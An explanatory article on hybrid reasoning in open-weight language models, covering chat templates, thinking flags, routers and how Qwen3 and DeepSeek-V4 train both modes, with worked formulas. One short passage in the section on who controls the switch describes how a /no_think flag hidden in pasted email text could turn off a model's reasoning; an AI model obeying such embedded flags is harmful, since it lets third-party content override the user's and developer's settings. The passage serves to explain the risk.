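# Hybrid reasoning in open-weight models and tool use inside the chain of thought

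## Background on reasoning traces, open weights and tool calls

A large language model can answer a question straight away, or it can first write out its working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, warns against taking the term "reasoning model" literally. In this field, it means only a model that outputs intermediate text working through the task step by step.

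Developers first released reasoning models and ordinary chat models as separate products. The *Qwen3 Technical Report*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a single model with a thinking mode, which writes a trace, and a non-thinking mode, which does not, so users don't have to switch models. This kind of model is called a hybrid reasoning model. Over the same period, models began to search the web, run programs and crop images partway through a trace, then continue from the results. Many of these systems are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters (the weights) and run them under a licence.

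### Tokens, and why written steps help

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and special markers. Given all the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole response y of T tokens to a prompt x is therefore a product of single steps:

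p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

In April 2026, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison ran a compressed copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B locally with reasoning switched on, and asked in nine words for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle (Willison, 2026). The server counted 20 input tokens, presumably the nine words plus formatting markers, and 4,444 output tokens. Generating the output took nearly three minutes at about 26 tokens a second.

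A model runs each token through a fixed number of layers, so a token takes roughly the same amount of arithmetic whether the question is easy or hard. By a common rule of thumb, one token takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of parameters in use, and T tokens take about 2NT. This leaves out the attention mechanism, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. Qwen4-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). By the rule of thumb, a three-token answer from this model takes about 18 billion operations. A 4,000-token trace before that answer adds 24 trillion, more than a thousand times as many.

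Layers run one after another, so one pass is also limited to as many dependent steps as the network has layers. The usual way to count the positive divisors of 360, for example, is to factor it into 2³ · 3² · 5, add one to each exponent and multiply the results, which gives 4 · 3 · 2 = 24. A model that has written down the factorisation can read it back as input when it gets to the exponents, whereas a model that answers at once has to complete every step before its first visible token.

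Extra tokens only give a model room for computation, which it can waste. In August 2026, Willison said Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B was excellent but "defaults to wildly overthinking things".

### Training on checked answers

One way to teach a model to write traces is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses that include traces, then adjust the weights to make each token of those responses more probable. In distillation, another model, usually a stronger one, writes the responses, and the student model learns to imitate them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this in January 2025, when it trained several small models on text from its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

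OpenAI popularised reasoning models with o1 in September 2024 but did not publish how it trained them. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with downloadable weights and a description of its training method. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The rewards are called verifiable because a program can check the answer, using a symbolic checker for maths and a compiler or unit tests for code.

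The divisor question shows how it works. The model writes, say, eight separate responses to it, each with a trace and a final answer. A program extracts the final answers and compares them with 24. Three match and score 1, and five do not and score 0. (As Raschka explains, a further reward depends on the format of the response.) The training algorithm then has to turn these scores into changes to the weights. DeepSeek used a rule named group relative policy optimisation, which compares each response with the others in its group:

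advantage of response i = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here the mean is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The update makes the tokens of the correct responses more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. If all eight responses had been right or all eight wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. Training therefore needs questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

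This procedure does not grade the trace, but the update acts on the whole response, trace included. If a response makes two mistakes in counting the divisors of 360 that cancel out, it gets the same reward of 1 as a response that factors 360 correctly, and the update makes its mistaken steps more probable along with its answer. Raschka writes that R1's trace "was not used for training or updating the model", which is right about the score but could mislead about the update.

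DeepSeek tried using the intermediate steps as a training signal and reported that it did not help. Rewarding the outcome was enough for the model to learn to write explanations, go back over them and correct its own mistakes. But this reward does not directly train the model to write traces that state what determined the answer. Researchers call such traces faithful and have to test for faithfulness separately.

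### The software around the model

A chat template converts the conversation a user sees, along with any settings, into the single string of tokens that the model reads. Developers of open-weight models usually publish the template alongside the weights, and Willison has started reading these templates to find out what new models can do. The Chinese company Tencent released the open-weight model Hy4 Preview in August 2026, and he worked out from its template that it has only two reasoning settings, "high" and none.

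A model by itself can only produce tokens. To search the web, it writes a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a search function and a query. A program called the harness reads the call, runs the search and puts the results into the model's context. The harness also controls how much of a long session stays in that context and when to stop. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming, and Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* lists both among the tools that Amazon built its Ergo model to work with.

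Sessions with tool calls can be long. *Kimi K2 Thinking* (Willison, 2025) quotes a claim by the Chinese company Moonshot AI that its model of that name keeps its tool use stable over 200 to 300 calls in a row. Amazon (2026) reports that its own model, Ergo, took an average of 14.3 minutes per task in an internal software-engineering evaluation, compared with 21.7 minutes for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Scores from such evaluations depend on both the model and the harness, since a different harness can supply other tools or end the session sooner.

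### What open weights give a user

Open source requires more than open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B under Apache 2.0, which allows modification and commercial use, but other licences are more restrictive. According to Willison, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to models and have revenue above 20 million dollars over twelve months. Hardware also limits who can run a model. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, while Willison considers 27 billion parameters an excellent size for a reasonably good laptop.

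Access to the raw trace matters most here. Someone who runs the weights receives every token the model generates, and can log the trace, cut it short or edit it before the model continues. With a closed service, the company decides what to pass on. OpenAI withheld o1's raw traces and showed users a summary, citing competitive advantage among its reasons. A rival could use the traces for distillation. By contrast, Anthropic showed the trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also a closed model, at launch.

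Raw traces often look rougher than the answers that follow them. Willison quotes one that Hy4 Preview wrote while working on the same pelican drawing: "Let's maybe add a helmet? It could improve riding theme, but may obscure head." The model then considered sunglasses and water and rejected both. Willison guesses that the English is clipped because full grammar would use extra tokens and serve no purpose in hidden text.

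Self-hosting also removes a layer of protection. The Russian-language article *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports that when the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4, it warned that the safeguards on its hosted service would not carry over to copies that others run. Anyone who deploys the model therefore has to build their own safeguards.

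Open-weight models are now close enough to closed ones that findings about them matter beyond open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date each major open model's weights were released with the date the first closed model with the same score on a common index became publicly available. The lag was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights released by Moonshot on 4 November 2026) and 175 days for Ergo (released on 1 December). Raschka notes that companies may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lag could be longer.

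### Releases up to December 2026

| Date | Model | Weights | Reasoning and tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | o1 (preview), OpenAI | Closed | Writes a trace before it answers |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Comes with a published RLVR recipe |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic | Closed | Early hybrid reasoning model |
| April 2025 | o3, OpenAI | Closed | Calls tools within its trace, including tools that crop and zoom images |
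| April 2025 | Qwen3, Alibaba | Open | Thinking and non-thinking modes, with a budget for the trace |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss, OpenAI | Open | Low, medium or high reasoning effort |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | Both modes in one model |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | Open | Reasons between tool calls |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 | Open | Two preview models, Pro and Flash; Willison ran an August update of Pro at low, medium and high effort |
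| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | Open | Low, medium or max effort |
| August 2026 | Qwen 3.8 27B, Alibaba | Open | Long traces by default |
| By 1 November 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Open | Low, medium or high effort |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI | Open | Low, medium or max effort |
| December 2026 | Ergo, Amazon | Open | Amazon's term is "agentic reasoning model" |
| December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B, Alibaba | Open | Four levels of effort, or none |

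A developer that opens one model may keep the next one closed. Alibaba held back the weights of Qwen 3.7 Max in May 2026 but, Willison notes, reversed that decision with Qwen 3.8 Max in July. In November it changed course again, and Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the new 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship would stay closed. The much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B followed with open weights about three weeks later.

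Across these releases, users and developers have gained some control over how much a model reasons before it answers. At first they chose between two modes, but increasingly they set a level of effort, and in some models the lowest level turns reasoning off. Models have also begun to use tools while they reason, so a trace that once depended only on the prompt and the weights now also depends on search results, program output and cropped images.

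## How one model is told to think or to answer at once

Switching a hybrid reasoning model between modes changes only the text it receives, not its weights. In symbols, the chat template T turns messages m and settings s into a string x, from which the model, with weights θ, generates its response y:

x = T(m, s)

y ~ p_θ(y | x)

The setting s appears only in the first line, so it can affect the response only through the string x. Anyone who runs the weights can print x to check which mode they asked for.

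### The same question in both modes

Suppose a user asks Qwen3, "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" The template puts special markers around the question to show where each turn begins and ends and whose turn it is. The model thinks by default, but a user can prevent this by typing /no_think after the question. A developer can instead pass enable_thinking=False to the template, which then starts the model's turn with an empty think block, an opening and a closing think tag with only line breaks between them. Each column, read from top to bottom, gives the whole string and what the model adds to it.

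| Part of the string | Thinking | Non-thinking, by flag | Non-thinking, by parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's turn opens | Marker and the word "user" | Same | Same |
| Message | How many positive divisors does 360 have? | How many positive divisors does 360 have? /no_think | How many positive divisors does 360 have? |
| User's turn closes, model's turn opens | Markers and the word "assistant" | Same | Same |
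| Template adds | Nothing | Nothing | Empty think block |
| Model generates | Opening think tag, trace, closing think tag, answer | Empty think block, answer | Answer |

Alibaba's training examples for non-thinking mode in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* contain both the /no_think flag and an empty thinking block, so the model learned to write the empty block itself when a message ends in /no_think. This relies on the model following the flag, whereas enable_thinking=False inserts the block before the model generates anything.

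The /think flag is mainly useful in longer conversations. Alibaba put several flags in some of its training conversations and made each response follow the most recent one, so a /think in the third message cancels a /no_think in the first. The flag has little effect when enable_thinking=False, because the template has already closed the thinking block before the model starts.

In thinking mode, the model generates a trace r and then an answer a that depends on it:

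p(r, a | x) = p(r | x) · p(a | x, r)

With the empty block, the template supplies an empty reasoning trace, and the model generates only the answer, with probability p(a | x, r = empty). This works because the model has seen many training examples in which a finished answer follows the closing tag. The tag doesn't prevent further reasoning, and models sometimes reason in the visible answer. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, trained Qwen3 models in non-thinking mode to match the predictions of the same models in thinking mode. Afterwards, the models often reasoned in the first person straight after the empty block, then wrote a second closing tag.

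### How other models write the setting

A single tag at the end of the prompt determines whether DeepSeek-V4 thinks before it responds. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a thinking response starts with the opening think tag and a non-thinking response with the closing one. When tools are available, the prompt also contains instructions, which are the same in both modes. They tell the model that after an opening tag it must finish its reasoning before it calls a tool or answers, and that otherwise it should go straight to the tool call or the answer.

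V4 has two thinking modes, Think High and Think Max, and both start with the opening tag. Think Max also adds three sentences to the start of the system prompt, which holds standing instructions for the model. They begin "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and require every intermediate step and rejected hypothesis. DeepSeek also used different reinforcement learning settings for each mode, including different length penalties, so the instruction is partly a label for behaviour the model learned in training. A similar instruction typed by a user may have less effect.

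In OpenAI's gpt-oss, a line in the system message, such as "Reasoning: high", sets how much the model reasons. This graded setting is called reasoning effort. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it is reportedly a number from 1 to 100.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give many other examples in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, which tested whether 25 open-weight models could recognise their own earlier messages and printed the strings that the templates produced. Thirteen of the models offered both modes, six offered only thinking and six only non-thinking. The two gpt-oss models were in the thinking-only group because their thinking can be set to low but not turned off.

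Alibaba changed its thinking-mode template between Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8. The earlier template only opened the think tag at the start of the model's turn. The later one also adds a system message that begins "Reasoning effort is set to xhigh" and includes instructions to check assumptions and consider alternatives.

Software now also handles flags that users once typed. Users of Tencent's earlier Hunyuan-A13B typed /think or /no_think themselves, according to The Decoder's *Tencent's open source model Hunyuan-A13B combines fast and slow reasoning*. When a developer turns reasoning off in GLM-4.6V-Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, the model's template appends the flag /nothink to the user's messages. With Tencent's Hy4 Preview, the developer sets a parameter.

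The position of the setting also affects how much text the server has to process. Servers save the intermediate results for text that a model has already processed, and can reuse them as long as everything up to that point stays the same. Changing a tag at the end of the string leaves those results usable, but changing the system prompt invalidates them because it comes first. Moving from Think High to Think Max changes the system prompt, so a user who does this in the middle of a long conversation makes the server process all of it again.

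Developers have not agreed on the levels or on the default:

| Model | Settings | If the request names none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 | Thinking, non-thinking | Thinking |
| gpt-oss | Low, medium, high | Medium |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, August 2026 release, on vLLM | Off, low, high, max | Off |
| Hy4 Preview | no_think, high | High |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Off, low, medium, xhigh | xhigh |

"High" is the top setting in gpt-oss, the second highest in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the only thinking setting in Hy4 Preview, so two results labelled "high" may not be comparable. Comparing models at their default settings can also be misleading. For example, Qwen3 reasons by default, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro on vLLM does not.

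### Who controls the switch

In Qwen3, the user can turn reasoning on or off from inside a message with flags such as /no_think. This is convenient, but the flags are ordinary text, so anything that ends up in the message can contain one. If a user pastes an email below a question and the email ends with /no_think, the flag might turn off the reasoning about that email.

A developer who builds a product on a model usually sets the mode for each request, perhaps from a button the user sees. vLLM, an open-source program for running models on servers, takes these settings from a field in the request and passes them to the template. The examples in vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Pro* set "thinking" to true and "reasoning_effort" to "high" or "max", and omit both settings for the non-thinking mode.

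The serving software assembles the final string, so it can override both the user and the developer. It supplies a value when neither has chosen one. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) ran a copy of the model packaged for LM Studio, a desktop program, with Alibaba's default reasoning level of xhigh unchanged. The model took 21 minutes to produce the pelican drawing he usually requests. With reasoning off, the same prompt took just over two minutes, but the drawing was worse. He advises users to start with low reasoning or none.

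### When the template is wrong or missing

Most chat templates are short programs in Jinja, a language for filling in text. Jinja ignores any variable that a template does not mention. If a developer sends enable_thinking=False to a template that only uses a variable called "thinking", the request succeeds but the mode does not change.

Tencent guards against part of this problem. Its template, quoted in *Introducing Hy4 Preview* (Willison, 2026), raises an error if reasoning_effort is set to anything except "high" or "no_think", so a request for "low" fails visibly. But if a developer misspells the parameter's name, the template finds no value and defaults to "high", so the model reasons even when the developer meant to turn reasoning off.

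DeepSeek's August release of V4-Pro has no Jinja template. According to vLLM, the company instead supplies a folder of helper scripts, with one function to turn messages into a string and another to turn the model's output back into a structured message. vLLM has its own built-in version of this encoding and applies it when the operator starts the server with the right option, so developers can send requests as usual.

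Software without such support has no template to run. Some programs stop with an error, while others fall back on a generic template, which is worse because the model still replies. The generic template would mark turns with tokens that DeepSeek did not use in training and would contain neither think tag, so the setting in the request would not affect the mode.

A Jinja template only builds the input, so other code has to separate the reasoning trace from the answer in the output. DeepSeek's second function does this. When the template has already written the opening think tag, as it does for Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8, the model's output contains only the closing tag. A program that searches for a matching pair finds none and may show the user the whole trace as if it were the answer. In non-thinking mode, the template has already written the closing tag too, so a program that treats everything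 before a closing tag as reasoning may classify the entire answer as reasoning and show the user nothing.

Small differences in formatting can also change a model's answer. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B a conversation that began with a message in the model's own turn, followed by a question about who wrote it. The template normally puts an empty think block before such a message. With the block in place and reasoning off, the model gave the correct answer, "you", an average probability of 0.79. When the researchers used a template option that leaves the block out, the probability fell to 0.10. With reasoning on, the model still answered correctly 63% of the time without the block.

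Other models depended less on such formatting. The gpt-oss template puts two extra tokens before an earlier answer. When the researchers hid these from the rest of the model's computation, the rate at which the larger gpt-oss model recognised its own messages fell from 97% to 94%, and the smaller model's rate fell from 77% to 61%. These results show that an empty block can carry information the model uses, so a developer who removes it from the conversation history is changing the input. They concern one unusual question, however, and do not show that a missing block damages answers in general.

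### Routing between separate models

A service can also offer quick and slow answers by choosing between two models, as OpenAI did when it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. A router sent each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. It took into account the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether it needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". In the notation used above, a router changes θ, while a hybrid model changes only x.

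A hybrid model's non-thinking mode generates fewer tokens but doesn't reduce the computation for each one. A router can save more computation on easy questions by sending them to a smaller model. Qwen3's largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, uses 22 billion parameters for each token in either mode, or about 44 billion operations by the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter. Qwen3-4B would need about 8 billion operations per token.

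However, the operator of a router has to keep several models running, and Alibaba cites the cost and complexity of this as a reason for combining the modes. Switching models also wastes computation, because one model cannot use the intermediate results saved for another. DeepSeek had this problem with the small separate models that chatbots often use for side tasks, such as deciding whether a question needs a web search. In the replacement that *DeepSeek-V4* describes, the software adds a special token to the string and the main model makes the decision itself, reusing what it has already computed.

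Router failures can be hard for users to diagnose. The day after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the router had broken down for part of the previous day and had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. A user who got a poor answer that day could not easily tell whether the reasoning model had made a mistake or had never received the question.

Software outside a hybrid model can also choose the thinking or non-thinking mode automatically for each message. The model's weights stay the same, but a wrong choice can still send a hard question to the non-thinking mode. An operator who hosts the model can find that error by reading the prompt string.

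## How both modes are trained into one set of weights

A flag or tag in the prompt changes how a model responds only if the model has been trained to follow it. Alibaba first trained Qwen3 to reason, then trained it to answer directly as well. DeepSeek trained separate versions of V4 for different levels of effort, then merged them into one model.

### Qwen3's four stages

Alibaba trained its largest Qwen3 models in four stages, starting from base models that had only learned to predict text. The first stage, which Alibaba calls a long chain-of-thought (CoT) cold start, uses supervised fine-tuning to show the model what a long reasoning trace looks like. The company collected problems in maths, code, logic and science, each with a verified answer or a set of test cases. It used an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to filter out questions that were hard to check or that the older model could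 answer correctly without written reasoning. The question about the divisors of 360 would probably have been too easy to keep.

For each remaining question, the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote several candidate responses. When it kept failing, people checked its responses by hand. Alibaba then discarded responses with wrong answers, heavy repetition, obvious guesswork, mixed languages, or a reasoning trace that disagreed with the answer. Agreement between the two doesn't show that the trace determined the answer.

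Alibaba used few examples and few training steps in the first stage so that the model would learn basic patterns of reasoning and still have room to find better ones in the second stage, which is reinforcement learning on checked answers.

That stage used the same group-relative rule as DeepSeek-R1 and only 3,995 questions, each with a way to check the answer. Alibaba chose the hardest questions that the model could still learn from and had not seen in the first stage. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the 235-billion-parameter model's score on AIME'24 rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 training steps. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, and the 2024 test has 30 questions.

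During this stage, Alibaba kept the model's entropy stable or slowly rising. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If entropy collapses, the model writes nearly the same response to a question every time. The responses then tend to get the same reward, which leaves the model nothing to learn from.

The third stage, thinking mode fusion, adds the non-thinking mode through more supervised fine-tuning. The training data combines examples with and without traces, and Alibaba made the two halves differently:

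- **Thinking examples.** The model from the second stage answered the questions from the first stage again, and Alibaba kept only the good responses. This method is known as rejection sampling. Because the model is learning from its own output, its existing way of reasoning should change little.
- **Non-thinking examples.** These cover a wider range of tasks, including coding, maths, creative writing, role-play and questions in many languages. Alibaba used automatically generated checklists to assess the responses, and it added extra translation tasks to help with languages for which it had little data.

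Fine-tuning raises the total log-probability of both kinds of example. With x for the prompt, r for the trace and a for the answer, as before, that total is:

Σ log p_θ(r, a | x) over thinking examples + Σ log p_θ(empty block, a | x) over non-thinking examples

Flags in x distinguish the two kinds of example, but Alibaba left the flag out of some thinking examples so that the model would reason by default. Both sums depend on the same weights θ, so an update that improves direct answers can also change how the model reasons.

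The fourth stage is general reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. Where possible, fixed rules score the responses. For other tasks, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compares a response with a reference answer, or a reward model trained on human preferences scores it. The tasks include obeying /think and /no_think and putting the think tags in the right places, so this stage directly rewards the model for switching modes correctly.

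### What fusion changed

Alibaba tested Qwen3-32B after each of the last three stages. All scores below are out of 100. The second stage has no non-thinking scores because the model did not have that mode yet.

| Test | Stage 2, thinking | Stage 3, thinking | Stage 3, non-thinking | Stage 4, thinking | Stage 4, non-thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME'24 (maths) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 28.5 | 81.4 | 31.0 |
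| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 31.1 | 65.7 | 31.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 50.4 | 68.4 | 54.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| CounterFactQA (spotting false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 64.3 | 68.1 | 66.4 |
| LengthCtrl (writing to a set length) | 62.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 | 73.5 | 87.3 |
| ToolUse (calling tools correctly) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 73.2 | 85.5 | 86.5 |

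The last two stages made the thinking mode much better at following instructions and calling tools, but slightly worse at hard maths and programming. It lost 2.4 points on AIME'24 and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench. Alibaba suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised abilities, and says it accepted the loss to make the model more versatile.

The AIME loss is less than one question out of 30. Alibaba averaged 64 attempts at each question, which reduces the effect of luck in any single attempt, but another set of 30 questions might give a different result. The 235-billion-parameter model shows no loss, if the two evaluations are comparable. It scored 85.1 at the end of its reasoning reinforcement learning and 85.7 when finished.

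These figures can't show how much of the loss came from putting two modes in one model, because fusion added the non-thinking mode and a broader range of tasks at the same time. More than half of the LiveCodeBench loss came in the fourth stage, when the model already had both modes. To isolate the effect of the second mode, Alibaba would have to train a thinking-only model on the same range of tasks and compare it with the hybrid model.

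Fusion alone also left the switch somewhat unreliable. Alibaba tested it with ThinkFollow, a set of conversations in which /think and /no_think appear at random. The model scored 88.7 after fusion and 98.9 after general reinforcement learning. If the score is the percentage of correct switches, the error rate fell from about 11% to about 1%.

### How smaller models inherit both modes

Alibaba distilled both modes from larger models into its six smaller ones, which range from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, rather than repeating the four stages for them.

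In the first phase, the larger models (the teachers) wrote responses in both thinking and non-thinking mode, and the smaller models (the students) learned to imitate those responses. This is off-policy distillation, because the students train on text that another model wrote.

The second phase is on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the responses itself, in either mode. At each position, the teacher computes probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The teachers were Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B.

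On-policy distillation trains the student to recover from its own mistakes. Suppose the student is counting the divisors of 360 and fails to add one to an exponent. A good response written by the teacher would not contain that error, so imitation alone would not show the student how to correct it. In on-policy distillation, the teacher evaluates the student's own text, and after the error it may give a high probability to a token that starts a correction. The student also gets feedback at every token, whereas reinforcement learning on checked answers gives one score for the whole response.

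Alibaba compared the two methods by starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model after off-policy distillation, using only maths and code questions:

| Training | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPU hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

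Distillation gave better results with a tenth of the GPU hours. That figure excludes the hours spent training the teachers, so only a developer who already has a stronger model gets the saving. Elsewhere in the report, Alibaba says distillation takes a tenth of the GPU hours of the whole four-stage process, but this experiment measured only the final step.

The Qwen3 Technical Report has weaker evidence for its claim that distillation helps the student explore more solutions. Alibaba measured the percentage of questions that a model answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left this score unchanged, while distillation raised it from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME'24 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME'25. Each test has 30 questions, so each gain amounts to one more question solved.

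The switch does survive distillation. The finished Qwen3-8B scores 76.0 on AIME'24 in thinking mode and 29.1 in non-thinking mode.

### DeepSeek-V4's specialists

DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as maths, coding, instruction following and tasks that require tools. Each went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. For tasks that simple rules can't check, the model being trained also judged responses against written criteria, and DeepSeek trained it to answer and to judge together.

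According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for V4's three modes, each with its own length penalty and context window during reinforcement learning. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can work with. A response that reaches the limit before giving its answer usually earns no reward, so a small window also favours short reasoning.

DeepSeek describes the length penalties without giving a formula. A simple one would be:

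reward = c − λL

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the length of the response in thousands of tokens, and λ is the price per thousand tokens. Suppose a model can try a hard question in two ways. A short attempt takes 2,000 tokens and succeeds 40% of the time, while a long one takes 8,000 tokens and succeeds 80% of the time. The average rewards depend on λ:

| λ | Short attempt | Long attempt |
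| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.40 − 0.04 = 0.36 | 0.80 − 0.16 = 0.64 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.80 = 0.00 |

Training favours the long attempt under the lower length penalty and the short one under the higher penalty, even though the short attempt succeeds half as often. Training on the same questions can therefore produce one specialist that reasons at length and another that stops early. When both attempts answer an easy question correctly, the short one gets a higher reward under either penalty.

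A length penalty also lets the model learn from a group in which every response is correct. The shorter responses get a positive advantage and the longer ones a negative advantage, so the model keeps learning to write less.

### Merging the specialists

For V4, DeepSeek merged more than ten specialist teachers into one student through on-policy distillation. This entirely replaced the mixed-task reinforcement learning stage used for its previous model, V3.2. DeepSeek says the new method avoids the performance loss that often comes from mixed reinforcement learning or from combining the specialists' weights directly.

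The student learns by minimising this loss:

L_OPD(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ), for i = 1, …, N

The symbols mean the following:

- L_OPD is the on-policy distillation loss, and θ stands for the student's weights.
- N is the number of teachers, and i is the number of a particular teacher.
- wᵢ is the weight that DeepSeek gives to teacher i, usually according to its importance.
- π_θ is the student's probability distribution over responses, and π_Eᵢ is that of teacher i (E stands for expert).
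- D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical.

At a single position in the text, the divergence between the student and a teacher is:

D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ) = Σᵥ π_θ(v) · ln(π_θ(v) / π_Eᵢ(v))

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary. Training applies this at each position in responses that the student has written. The measure is called the reverse divergence because the student's probabilities weight the terms, whereas imitating a teacher's text corresponds to weighting by the teacher's probabilities. The reverse form heavily penalises a student that often writes tokens the teacher would rarely write.

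As an example, take a vocabulary of two tokens. The student is partway through a trace and can write either "Wait", to continue reasoning, or the closing think tag, to stop. The probabilities are invented:

| Next token | Student | Think High teacher | Think Max teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Wait" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Closing think tag | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The divergences are:

Think High: 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.458 − 0.235 = 0.223

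Think Max: 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511

If each teacher has a weight of 0.5, the loss is 0.5 · 0.223 + 0.5 · 0.511 = 0.367. The largest term, 0.805, arises because the student often stops where the Think Max teacher almost never would.

If both teachers graded the student on the same prompt, its lowest possible loss would be 0.347, reached by writing "Wait" with probability 0.6, which matches neither teacher. The prompts therefore have to differ between modes. V4's Think Max prompts begin with an extra instruction, so the student can learn a probability of 0.9 when that instruction is present and 0.2 when it is absent. The loss can then fall to zero for both teachers. DeepSeek sorts its training examples by teacher, which suggests that it matches each example with one teacher in this way.

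A mismatch between the student's mode and the teacher's may be why the self-distilled models of Adhinarta and colleagues reasoned in their visible answers.

DeepSeek calculates the divergence over every token in the vocabulary. Earlier work usually saved computation by using only the token the student had written, with ln(π_E / π_θ) as that token's advantage. In the Think High example, this gives −0.916 if the student writes "Wait" and +0.470 if it writes the closing tag. The average is −0.223, the exact divergence with its sign reversed, but a single value can be far from that average. DeepSeek says that this noise often makes training unstable.

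Storing the teacher's probabilities for the more exact method would take a lot of space. V4's vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so the probabilities for a 100,000-token response would come to over 10 billion numbers, or over 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. DeepSeek therefore stores only the output of the teacher's last layer, which is much smaller, and recalculates the probabilities during training.

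A developer also needs the teacher's probabilities to do this. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can compute them, but a closed service usually provides only text.

### Merging by imitation

Zhipu AI combined parts of both approaches in GLM-4.5, released in July 2025. It first trained separate experts in reasoning, tool-based tasks and general chat, much as DeepSeek later did for V4. It then merged them by supervised fine-tuning on the experts' responses. Some examples included full reasoning traces and others had none, because some exchanges, such as small talk, rarely need long reasoning.

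This is simpler than DeepSeek's merge, since the experts can write their responses once and do not have to score the student's text. However, the student gets less practice recovering from its own mistakes, and the developer has to choose the balance of examples. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) recommends using more non-thinking data than usual and training in two phases.

### Why Alibaba split its models

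In July 2025, three months after releasing Qwen3, Alibaba dropped the switch between modes and replaced Qwen3-235B-A22B with two models, an Instruct version that answers directly and a Thinking version that reasons first. The cloud company Nebius (2025) quotes the Qwen team as saying that, after talking with the community, it would train the two separately "so we can get the best quality possible". Qwen's documentation also mentions insights from further research. Alibaba split the 30-billion-parameter model in the same way on 29 and 30 July (Willison, 2025, *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*).

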